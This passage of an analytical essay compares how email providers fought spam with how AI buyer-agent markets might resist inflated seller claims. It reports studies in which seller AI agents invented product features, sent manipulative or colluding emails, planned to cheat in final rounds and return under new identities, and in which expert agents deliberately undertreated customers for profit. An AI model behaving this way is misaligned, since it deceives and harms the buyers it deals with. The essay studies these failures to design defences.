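Spam also made email worse for people who never sent any. Filters blocked some wanted mail along with the spam, and the 2002 blocks on whole countries cut off lawful senders. Spammers didn't have to compensate anyone for that harm, so it gave them no reason to send less. Similarly, when a seller inflates its claims, honest rivals lose sales and buyers trust all listings less, but the seller doesn't have to compensate anyone.

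Spam did much of its harm through volume, but a buyer agent can easily read a hundred extra listings. The agent is harmed instead when good and bad listings become alike. The closer parallel is with innocent words, which spammers overused until retrained filters counted them against honest mail too. If buyer agents learn to distrust a long list of fields because useless tools copy it, they will also mark down a capable tool with the same list, even though every item is true.

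### Whether honest seller models can protect buyers

In 16 of the 20 tool markets, only the seller models' restraint in making claims protected buyers. Nobody had told the models to be honest, and inflated claims could have won them sales. If developers can train that restraint into the models most sellers use, sellers' claims might stay informative in many markets without anyone checking them.

There are good reasons to think this could work for ordinary sellers. Most shops will probably use a well-known model unmodified, so its default behaviour matters a great deal. Some developers publish the values they train for, as Anthropic does in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), though Anthropic says the document doesn't fully fit some of its specialised models. Honesty also may not reduce a seller's performance much. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li,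 Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. It classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and the better-performing models were no more likely to send such emails.

The main objection is that sellers choose their models. A vendor with an excellent tool gained nothing from severe toolflation, but a vendor with a useless one made sales only by lying. The sellers with the worst products therefore have the most reason to look for a less honest model. Email never depended on honest sending software, presumably because spammers could always use or write other software.

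Sellers can also make a model less honest without meaning to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One trained version of Llama won about 56% of comparisons with the original model, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. With the same training method, Qwen's share rose more, from 0.9% to 1.4%, though its sales barely improved. These increases are small in absolute terms, but the training was brief, and a seller could continue it for as long as sales kept rising.

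Telling a seller agent to be honest is an unreliable substitute for using a model that is honest by default. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, told seller agents to be honest but also pressured them to win sales, and the agents still invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases. They lied much less once complaints lowered their reputation and reduced their sales. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, found that GPT-4o sellers misstated quality when ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when they could stake a deposit that they would lose for making a false claim. The honesty instruction worked in the tool market, but those sellers faced less explicit pressure. A vendor that wants inflated claims can also leave the instruction out.

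Seller agents may also become less honest when their rivals are dishonest. In the vending simulation, an agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Choosing a trusted developer doesn't solve the problem, because Li and colleagues found that misalignment rates varied far more between models from the same company than between companies. Many of the false claims may not have been deliberate. Among the misaligned emails with recorded reasoning, that reasoning confirmed bad intent in only 15%. Agents often stated facts without first checking them, so a seller model has to be careful as well as honest.

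Honest seller models will probably slow the inflation of claims, but they are unlikely to protect buyers on their own. An experiment is still needed on a mixed market, where the seller of one useless tool uses a dishonest model and the sellers of nine other tools use honest ones. The dishonest seller might do especially well, because the accuracy of the other listings would give buyer agents good reason to believe its claims. If it gained little, sellers would have much less reason to switch to dishonest models, and the case for relying on trained honesty would be stronger.

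Tang and colleagues propose testing models as sellers before deployment. The tester gives a model accurate information about a product and a reason to overstate it, then counts the claims that the information contradicts. A platform can't easily tell which model wrote a listing, but it could count unsupported claims if it had a sample of what each product does. In all four markets where buyers' success collapsed, the count of unsupported claims passed the highest level reached in the other 16 markets within three rewrites. This happened before buyers' success first fell or in the same round.

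## How reputation disciplines senders, and whether it can discipline seller agents

Dishonest sellers can choose a less honest model, so buyers need protection that works whatever software the seller runs. Email providers gained some protection of this kind by judging the sender as well as the message. They use a sender's reputation, the record of its past conduct, to decide how to treat its new mail. Rewording a message doesn't change that record, but spammers can send the next message under another name, so a reputation system needs a reliable way to identify senders.

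### Judging the sender's address

The simplest reputation system is a blocklist. An organisation collects reports of spam and publishes the numerical internet addresses, or IP addresses, of the computers that sent it. When a computer tries to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up its address and can refuse the connection before reading any of the message. Blocklists are fast, but somebody has to keep them up to date, and an IP address doesn't reliably identify the sender. Spammers move from one address to another, often by taking over strangers' computers, and an honest company that rents an address may inherit the previous user's bad record.

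A server can also assess an address it has never dealt with by estimating, for example, how far the message has travelled and how close the address is to others that send mail. Closeness is useful because hijacked computers tend to cluster in the same ranges of addresses. A spammer has to obtain computers in other places to fake these signs, which is harder than changing a few words in a message.

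A domain name, the part of an email address after the @ sign, is a better identity because a company can keep it when it changes servers. But anyone can write any domain in the "from" line, so a provider can't keep a fair record for a domain until it knows which messages really came from that domain.

### How email proves who sent a message

Three standards now establish this together. Suppose a shop at vacuums.example emails its customers.

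SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the computer delivering a message is authorised to send mail for the domain in the message's return address. The shop lists its authorised computers in DNS, the internet's public directory of domains, and the receiving server checks the delivering computer against that list. SPF often fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding computer isn't on the shop's list. It also ignores the "from" line, and most readers never see the return address it checks.

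With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's server uses a secret key to sign the message's text and some of its headers, such as the subject line. The receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from the shop's DNS entry. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts. The signature usually survives forwarding, but the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the "from" line.

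DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap by requiring the domain in the "from" line to match a domain that SPF or DKIM has verified. The shop also publishes a policy in which it asks receivers to deliver failing messages, put them in the spam folder or reject them. Receivers can send the shop reports showing who is using its name.

Suppose a spammer writes vacuums.example in the "from" line but sends the message through spam.example. SPF and DKIM may pass, because the spammer can set them up for spam.example, but DMARC fails because neither verified domain matches the "from" line. The spammer could pass all three checks by registering vacuums-sale.example and setting up the standards correctly for that domain. Authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest, but it does prove which domain sent a message, so the provider can use that domain's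 record to judge its new messages.

### How Gmail scored senders

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes an early system of this kind at Gmail. The system used SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM, to identify the sending domain, then scored the domain with a simple formula. Most filters of the time relied on IP addresses, but Gmail avoided this (Metro, 2007, *Gmail's spam filtering*).

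In simplified form, a score like this is the percentage of a domain's mail that users seem to want:

score = 100 × (messages the filter delivers − delivered messages that users report as spam + messages that users rescue from the spam folder) ÷ all messages from the domain.

Suppose a shop sends 1,000 messages. The content filter delivers 900 and puts 100 in the spam folder. Users report 60 of the delivered messages as spam and rescue 20 from the spam folder, so the shop's score is 100 × (900 − 60 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 86. A spammer also sends 1,000 messages, worded well enough for the filter to deliver 700. Users report 500 of those and rescue none of the rest, so the spammer's score is 20. The provider can then send the spammer's next mailing straight to the spam folder, even if its wording looks innocent, and use the content filter for senders with middling scores.

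The reputation score partly reflects the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly sends a shop's mail to the spam folder and nobody looks there, the shop's score falls and the filter diverts more of its mail. Spammers can also open many accounts, known as Sybil identities (false identities run by one party), and use them to mark their messages as not spam.

Reputation can help honest senders too. In 2007, five large American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. Buchheit (2007), who created Gmail, replied in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* that a good reputation system could deliver high-volume mail reliably without penalising charities and startups that couldn't pay. By 2009, most large providers used sender reputation, according to the anti-abuse industry group MAAWG (2009). A small provider may see too little mail from each sender to score that sender,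 and Singaraju and Kang (2007) proposed in *RepuScore* that organisations share their records of senders' past conduct.

### Rules for bulk senders

While many honest senders didn't authenticate their mail, providers could infer little from a missing signature. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google counted anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts as a bulk sender. Bulk senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing email and keep spam reports from users below 0.3% of delivered messages. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025.

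Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. This shows that senders will adopt authentication when a provider makes delivery depend on it. The drop doesn't show that spam fell by a similar amount, because spammers can authenticate their mail too.

### Starting again under a new name

A domain costs about ten dollars a year, so a spammer with a ruined reputation score can abandon it and start again under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can return under a new name for free. If people trusted every newcomer, a cheat could change names after each offence and escape punishment. Cooperation can survive if established members treat every newcomer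 badly for a while before trusting them. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does substantially better while names are free.

For example, suppose an established seller earns $100 a month and could make an extra $250 by cheating its customers once. If it could then switch to a new name and still earn $100 a month, cheating would always be profitable. If a new name earned only $20 a month for its first four months, switching would cost 4 × $80, or $320, which is more than the seller would gain by cheating. But every honest newcomer would lose the same $320. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted authority could issue each person one free name that the person can't replace. A cheat would then be unable to escape its record, and newcomers wouldn't have to go through months of low earnings.

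Mailbox providers are wary of domains they haven't seen before, so companies usually start with small mailings from a new domain and gradually send more. This process is hardest on small senders.

### When a seller agent can cash in its reputation

Paying dues works if a seller with a good reputation has more to lose by cheating, but such a seller may also have more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that attracts business through its reputation, which combines an average score with the depth of the record behind it. In each period the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take some of the money they have entrusted to it and restart with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

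If reputation changes very slowly, an honest agent's business stays about the same size, and cheating pays when

θ*v* − κ + β*R* > *fv* ÷ (1 − β).

The left side is the value of cheating. The agent handles business worth *v* per period and can steal a share θ of it. It pays κ to start again under a new identity worth *R*. β is how much it values money in the next period relative to this one. The right side is the value of all the future fees it would earn by staying honest, where *f* is the fee per dollar of business.

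Suppose the agent handles $1,000 a month, charges 6% and could steal 70%, the shares that Gatta and colleagues use in most of their calculations. If it values next month's money at 95% of this month's, the fees it would earn by staying honest are worth $60 ÷ 0.05, or $1,200. Cheating brings in $700, minus perhaps $50 to set up a new identity, so the agent stays honest if that identity would be worth nothing. If it could rebuild its reputation quickly enough for the new identity to be worth $600, cheating would bring in $700 − $50 + 0.95 × $600, or $1,220, slightly more than honesty.

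A less patient agent, with a weight of 90%, values its future fees at only $600. It would cheat for $650 even if the new identity were worth nothing. With $300 of monthly business, the same agent would stay honest, because cheating would bring $160, less than the $180 its future fees would be worth. It would cheat only once its business passed $500 a month. In this slow-changing case, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever θ(1 − β) is larger than *f*. A buyer agent that simply trusts the sellers with the best records could be sending money to those with the most reason to cheat.

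A stake, or deposit that the agent loses if it cheats, can remove the temptation to cheat. If the impatient agent had to deposit 20% of its monthly business, or $200, cheating would bring $450 instead of $650. Tying up the $200 might cost it $6 a month, which would reduce the value of its future fees to $540, but that is more than it would gain by cheating. However, stakes also make honest business less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond by putting less effort into quality.

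Deterrence also depends on what happens to a seller's reputation after it cheats. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically, the agent generally cheated in fewer situations if misconduct forced it to start from nothing than if it kept its identity with a lower score. A rating that averages years of sales may barely move after one fraud, so a marketplace would deter more fraud by erasing the seller's record.

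These are calculations from a model, not observations of real sellers. The 70% figure also assumes an agent that steals its customers' money. A shop that ships a noisier vacuum cleaner than it promised gains much less from each sale than a thief does, so less future business is enough to keep it honest. Most shops also have an owner whom a customer can sue.

### Reputations for less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to mid-May, covering about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records. Most agents existed in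 name only, and 3% to 15% had a valid description that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of one feedback record | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

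At these prices, almost anyone can afford to fabricate a reputation. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m* out of 100, the number of perfect ratings that will raise its average to a target *T* is

*n*(*T* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *T*), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings that average 85 needs five perfect ones to reach 90, which would cost about 1.4 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. The registry also doesn't require ratings to be between 0 and 100. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The rule against rating one's own agent offers little protection, because the owner can do it from a new account.

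Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since a company might set up accounts for many separate customers. But many of the flagged groups moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and using the same labels, which looks much more like automation than separate customers. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

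The registry is a poor guide to how ratings would work on an established marketplace. Its designers warned against using the raw average and expected other services to filter the reviews, but those services had barely begun to appear. Very little money was at stake, too, as the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments. That is still about 259 times the cost of a fake rating, so manipulation could be profitable.

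The researchers recommend accepting only feedback that refers to a real payment or task, using the median instead of the average, and limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source. Proof of payment isn't enough by itself, because a seller can buy from its own agent and get the money back. It helps more when each purchase costs the seller money it can't recover, such as a marketplace's commission. With a 10% commission, a fake review of a $150 vacuum cleaner would cost $15, more than 5,000 times the cost of a fake review on Base.

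### Simulated markets with ratings and complaints

In three simulations from 2026, AI agents traded under some form of reputation. Their results differ on how much reputation helps, mainly because the buyers used it differently.

Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller made $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one, and $6 on a poor one it advertised as good. In the markets where ratings were the only check, the researchers asked sellers about their plans. Every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when its rating would no longer matter, and 63% of the answers showed an intention to return under a new identity. With ratings alone, an average of about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were poor products advertised as good. With optional deposits, the average fell to 14 of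 462 sales (3%).

However, the buyers had more than enough money to buy every product on offer, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. The simulation shows what sellers may do when ratings have no consequences, but not whether ratings would discipline sellers whose buyers could buy elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues made reputation affect sales. The platform in their simulation never learns whether a claim is true. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's reputation by

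*c*(1 + λ*r*) × (*D* − τ), or by nothing if *D* is below τ.

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. Satisfied customers complained by mistake about 5% of the time, and the platform forgave complaint rates up to 7.5%, so an honest seller normally faced no penalty. The researchers set λ at about 3.6, so each excess complaint penalized a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as heavily as one with no reputation. They assumed that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each complaint about that seller is a sign of more deception.

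Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under the five other penalties in the test. Dishonest sellers lost customers, which protected buyers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the seller agents wrote. The large drop in invented features described earlier came only when the researchers also gave the agent a note, after its score fell, suggesting that it reconsider its recent changes. With a lasting version of the note, the share of added claims that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A seller that wants to lie can leave the note out, so the loss of customers is the more dependable protection.

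The rule also needs deceived customers to complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. A perfectly calculating seller could lie just rarely enough to stay within the forgiven rate, though this would mislead only about 2% of buyers under the original conditions. If only 30% of deceived buyers complained, it would mislead about 9%. Complaints can't protect buyers from lies they never discover. A buyer will probably notice that a vacuum cleaner is much louder than promised, but may never find out that the "organic" cotton they paid extra for isn't organic.

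*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied services whose quality customers can't easily judge, such as medical care or financial advice. In each market, four expert agents competed over 16 rounds for four customer agents, all running on GPT-5.1. A customer had either a small problem or a big one, and only the expert knew which. The cheap treatment cured only small problems, so an expert could cheat by giving it for a big problem and charging the higher price. Customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds in only some of the markets.

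Experts told to maximise their own income planned to give the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem, whether or not customers could recognise them. The customers kept coming back once prices were low enough. Over the 16 rounds, the four customers together earned $55 when they could recognise the experts and $160 when they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184, but the experts still gave the wrong treatment for 87% of big problems, down from almost 100%. In an earlier experiment with people in the same game, the rates were 64% with recognition and 73% without.

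The customers in this simulation had only their own experience to rely on, with no public ratings, and everyone knew when the last round would be. Standard theory predicts that reputation won't help under those conditions. It is more worrying that customer agents still chose mainly by price when they could see a record of bad treatment. Shopping agents in ACES, by contrast, responded strongly to star ratings on the page. This suggests that agents may find it easier to use a ready-made score than to draw the right conclusion from past dealings.

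An agent's maker could therefore calculate the score outside the model and convert it into a dollar amount to add to the listed price. Suppose a $150 vacuum cleaner comes from a seller that disappoints 2% of its customers, and a $140 one from a seller that disappoints 15%. If a bad purchase costs the user $100 in wasted money and trouble, the expected totals are $152 and $155, so an agent that compared only the listed prices would choose the wrong vacuum cleaner.

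### Who has to prove their identity

The newest identity schemes in AI shopping apply mostly to the buyer's side. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent technology, covers two commercial systems from payment companies, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay. Visa's protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a proposed web standard that works much like DKIM. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request to a website with the matching secret key. The shop fetches the public key to check the signature. The signature covers the site's address and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later. Visa's version also lets the shop see whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay.

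Email recipients needed to know who was sending, but here the seller learns who is buying, which doesn't help a buyer agent judge whether the seller is honest. Web addresses and their security certificates show which domain the agent has reached, but a dishonest seller can have a genuine domain, just as a spammer can.

Some sellers do have identities that are hard to replace. Since June 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to verify the bank, tax and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. A banned seller can still return through a relative or a new company, but that takes far more effort than registering a domain. When an agent shops across the whole web, most of the sites it visits have no such check.

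Identifying buyers could still indirectly make seller reputations more reliable. If a buyer agent signs its requests and pays through a network that records the purchase, a rating service can confirm that a review came from a real order. The agent's maker can also link each order to its outcome, such as a return, and build a record of each seller across all its users.

### What sender reputation predicts for agent markets

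Reputation should help users when sellers can't easily replace their identities, when feedback comes from real purchases, and when buyer agents give reputation enough weight in their choices. Large email providers have had an advantage on all three. New domains have to build a reputation, complaints come from people who received the mail, and the filter applies the score automatically. In the blockchain registries, identities were easy to replace and there was almost no verified feedback. Customers in the expert market had useful experience but made little use of it.

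Even with all this in place, seller reputation will probably work more slowly than sender reputation, because people buy far less often than they receive email. Suppose good sellers draw complaints on 4% of orders and bad ones on 12%, and an agent's maker avoids any seller with four or more complaints in its first 50 orders. By chance, it would wrongly avoid about 14% of the good sellers and keep about 13% of the bad ones. After 500 orders, a suitable limit on complaints would correctly sort almost all sellers. A small seller might take years to reach 500 agent orders, so the makers of buyer agents have a reason to share their records, as Singaraju and Kang proposed for email. A maker with a large share of agent orders, as Muse had on Forter's network in late November 2026, could manage without sharing.

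Large marketplaces that verify their sellers are therefore likely to be the first to have useful reputations for seller agents, and open registries with free identities are likely to be the last. Buyer agents may favour marketplaces over independent shops for this reason, even when the shops are cheaper. The forecast would be wrong if an open registry that let anyone join and review for almost nothing still reliably identified dishonest sellers after a year of heavy use. It would also be wrong if buyer agents with access to seller scores from verified purchases bought from dishonest sellers as often as agents without them.

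## Making abuse unprofitable through costs and payment systems

A reputation takes time to build, and the threat of losing it doesn't deter a cheat who plans to disappear. Defenders can also reduce the cheat's profits by raising the cost of each attempt or making it harder to collect the money. Email defenders tried both. Schemes for charging senders mostly failed, because they burdened honest people or because spammers could make somebody else pay. Cutting off payments to the shops that spammers advertised was more effective.

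### What spam costs and what it earns

Rao and Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam costs American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide, so the harm is roughly 100 times the revenue.

The cost estimate is rough. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that $14 billion of it is users' time, assuming five seconds per message at $25 an hour. People he asked thought one second was closer, which would cut that part to $2.8 billion. Another $6.5 billion is spending on anti-spam technology, a guess about as large as one security company's annual revenue. At one second per message, the total would still be about $9 billion, more than 40 times what spammers and merchants earn. Gans suggests treating this cost as the price of an email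 system that lets strangers write to each other.

Sending spam is profitable when

share of messages that lead to a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message.

Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004) puts the market price of sending spam at 0.005 cents a message, or $50 per million. An advertiser that earns $50 per sale therefore breaks even with one sale per million messages.

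Computer scientists measured the actual rate by infiltrating a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sends spam. They altered 345 million emails advertising drugs so that the links led to a harmless copy of the shop. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), blocklists stopped about three-quarters of the messages, and the other 82 million led to 28 attempts to buy, or one for every 12 million messages sent. At the market price of $50 per million messages, each sale would have cost about $600 in sending fees, far more than the advertiser could earn from it. The campaign kept running anyway, probably because the people behind it owned the botnet and paid much less.

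Even so, the spammers' margin can't have been large, because the blocklists stopped three-quarters of their messages and so had already made each delivered message about four times as expensive. Charging senders therefore looked very promising, because a fee too small for an ordinary person to notice might have made most spam unprofitable.

### Charging senders

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to spend computing time on each message. In the best-known version, hashcash, the sender's computer attaches a stamp to each message. To make the stamp, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of digits. It changes the trial number until the result starts with enough zeros. If 20 binary zeros are required, this takes about a million attempts on average,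 but the recipient can check the stamp with one. A spammer can't reuse the stamp because it contains the address and the time.

Laurie and Clayton estimated how long a stamp would have to take to compute in order to limit spam. In the first version of their paper, from May 2004, they assumed that a spammer's computer cost 75 cents a day to run and that the spammer wanted to make $1 a day in profit. If stamps drove the price of spam back up to its old level of 0.1 cents a message, the spammer would need to send 1,750 messages a day to bring in $1.75. Each stamp would have to take about 50 seconds to keep the spammer below that number. But many spammers use hijacked computers, which cost them almost nothing. If spammers controlled a million of these, holding spam to 1% of wanted mail would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day.

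Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against the mail that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday.

| Purpose of the limit | Messages per day | Time per stamp | Customers over the daily limit | Customers over the equivalent hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make spam unprofitable on bought computers | 1,750 | 50 seconds | 0.13% | 1% |
| Hold spam to 1% of wanted mail if spammers control a million computers | 250 | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

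The hourly figures matter because spammers' computers run all day, while many people switch theirs on shortly before sending their mail. Some of the customers over the limits ran mailing lists, which could be exempted, but others were ordinary businesses. Spammers would also buy fast computers, and even the best puzzles of the time took four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest. In the revised version of September 2004, Laurie and Clayton concluded that any workable scheme would have to excuse honest senders from some of the work, and that this would make the scheme more complicated and easier to break.

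Requiring human effort had a similar problem. The advertised wage for solving CAPTCHAs fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009. If each solved puzzle gave a spammer an email account that sent 100 messages before the provider closed it, the cost of solving puzzles fell from about $100 to $10 per million messages.

Other proposals used real money. With a refundable deposit, the sender puts up a few cents and the recipient keeps them only if the message was unwelcome. If the deposit were 5 cents, a newsletter that 95% of its readers want would lose a quarter of a cent per message on average, while a spammer whose messages almost nobody wants would lose nearly $50,000 per million. A deposit is much better targeted than a stamp, because senders know better than anyone how welcome their mail is likely to be.

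Conversable Economist reports that Rao and Reiley were nevertheless lukewarm about paying recipients. Nobody had built a system that linked emails to payments, and spammers could hijack people's accounts, use them to send themselves thousands of messages and collect the money. Recipients could also keep the deposits on mail they were glad to get.

With paid delivery, the sender pays a fee for every message and the mailbox provider guarantees that it arrives. Goodmail was the best-known company to offer this. Buchheit noted that eBay's signed mail already had a reputation of 98.2 out of 100 at Gmail, enough for reliable delivery without paying. A fee also favours senders who expect to earn a lot from each message, whether or not people want to read it. At 1 cent each, a charity would pay $1,000 to write to 100,000 supporters. A lender writing to the same number of people would also pay $1,000,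 but would take in $5,000 if it earned $50 from one recipient in 1,000.

### Why cutting off payment worked better

A card payment involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the cardholder's bank, a card network such as Visa, the merchant's bank and the merchant. Anyone who buys from a spam-advertised shop can therefore find out, with help from their own bank, which bank collects the shop's money. Researchers who made 76 such purchases reported in 2011 that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of spam for drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. The banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

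*Priceless* (2012), by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, explains why these banks were such a bottleneck. A shop can replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Few banks accept merchants they consider high-risk, because a customer can dispute a payment months later and get the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. If the merchant has vanished, its bank has to pay. Banks protect themselves by holding back part of the merchant's revenue, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days. At 10% for 180 days, a shop with sales of $100,000 a month would have about $60,000 held back at any time, and could lose all of it if the bank closed its account.

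From 2011, Visa threatened banks with larger fines for serving illegal sellers, and owners of drug and software brands began making test purchases and complaining about the accounts that received the payments. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks through 429 successful orders over about two years. These networks ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. Nearly every account that was the subject of a complaint went out of use within 30 days. The table shows what happened at the next purchase after an account went out of use, with and without a complaint.

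| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed sellers out of their banks, but most sellers found another bank. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop taking orders after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, although that figure rests on only 16 accounts. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign did better because one company pursued every network and every new account it opened. People on Russian-language forums soon reported that all the counterfeit software networks had closed. Occasional complaints mostly raised sellers' costs, though a forced move to another bank could mean losing more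 than $1 million in held-back revenue.

The sellers adapted, as spammers had adapted to filters. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling other brands. Drug sellers disguised their payments as payments for groceries or cosmetics, and in the last two months of the study about 70% of drug payments were falsely labelled. Others tried to keep out investigators by phoning new customers or demanding a photo of their identity card. This drove away real customers too, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

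Sellers could also ask for another form of payment, but customers often didn't switch. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to change to Bitcoin.

Payment pressure couldn't stop spam that doesn't directly sell anything, which Virus Bulletin pointed out was true of much spam. For example, a spammer who sends messages to steal passwords doesn't need a merchant account.

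### Charging sellers to reach a buyer agent

Reading a listing might cost a buyer agent a tenth of a cent, while five seconds of a person's time at $25 an hour costs about 3.5 cents. Most of the harm from a pitch comes from the bad purchases it can cause, so a charge designed to protect the agent's attention targets the smaller problem.

Suppose an honest seller earns $15 on a quiet vacuum cleaner, and a dishonest one earns $60 by passing off a cheap, noisy model as quiet. If each wins one pitch in 20, the honest seller earns 75 cents per pitch and the dishonest one $3. A fee of $1 per pitch would drive out the honest seller and leave the dishonest one with a profit. In email, a fee would have hurt spammers most, because hardly anyone responded to their messages. But a false listing can win as often as a true one. In the tool markets, inflated descriptions reduced buyers' choices to little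 better than chance. A fee of a cent or so could still discourage sellers from flooding agents with thousands of near-identical offers.

A deposit works better if the seller loses it only after a bad sale. Suppose each seller puts up $150 per order and forfeits it if the product is noisier than promised. If 2% of the honest seller's machines are faulty, it loses $3 per sale on average and still earns $12. If 60% of the dishonest seller's customers notice the noise and prove it, that seller loses $90 per sale, more than the $60 it makes. In general, cheating stops paying when

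deposit > profit from a dishonest sale ÷ chance of losing the deposit.

If only 30% of deceived customers noticed, the deposit would have to exceed $200. Large deposits, like the stakes in the reputation model described earlier, require sellers to set aside money that small sellers may not have. Someone also has to judge disputes.

### Escrow, refunds and chargebacks

A right to a refund has much the same effect as a deposit equal to the price, without requiring the seller to put up the money in advance. It fails when the seller has disappeared. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive and match the description, so the seller can't keep the money without delivering what was promised. But the seller has to wait for the money, and dishonest buyers can refuse to confirm a good delivery. Escrow also works better for faults that buyers notice early. A user will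 notice on the first day that a vacuum cleaner is too loud, but its motor may fail months after the seller has been paid.

Chargebacks cover a longer period, and they give the seller's bank a reason to check whom it serves. Buyer agents could make them more effective by saving the listing at the moment of purchase. If a seller promised 60 decibels and the machine produces 75, the user then has a record of the promise. But agents could also file unjustified disputes with very little effort, and honest sellers would bear some of the cost.

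Sellers can keep disputes, like complaints, within the tolerated rate. McCoy and colleagues cite research on sellers of fake antivirus software who adjusted their refunds to keep chargebacks below the level at which banks or card networks would act. A seller agent could do this more precisely by refunding the customers most likely to complain.

Payment rules also can't do much about ordinary overpricing. If a true best-seller claim leads an agent to pay $17 too much for headphones, the user has still received what the listing described and has no grounds for a dispute. Refunds and chargebacks are therefore likely to reduce fraud against buyer agents much more than they reduce the small losses from persuasion.

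Every purchase an agent makes involves a payment, which closes much of the gap that Virus Bulletin saw in email. Agent makers could also make test purchases, as the brand owners did. Sellers would try to recognise these and behave well for the tester, especially now that some agents sign their requests. A maker could avoid this by placing test orders through the same agent its ordinary customers use, with the same kind of signature and payment method.

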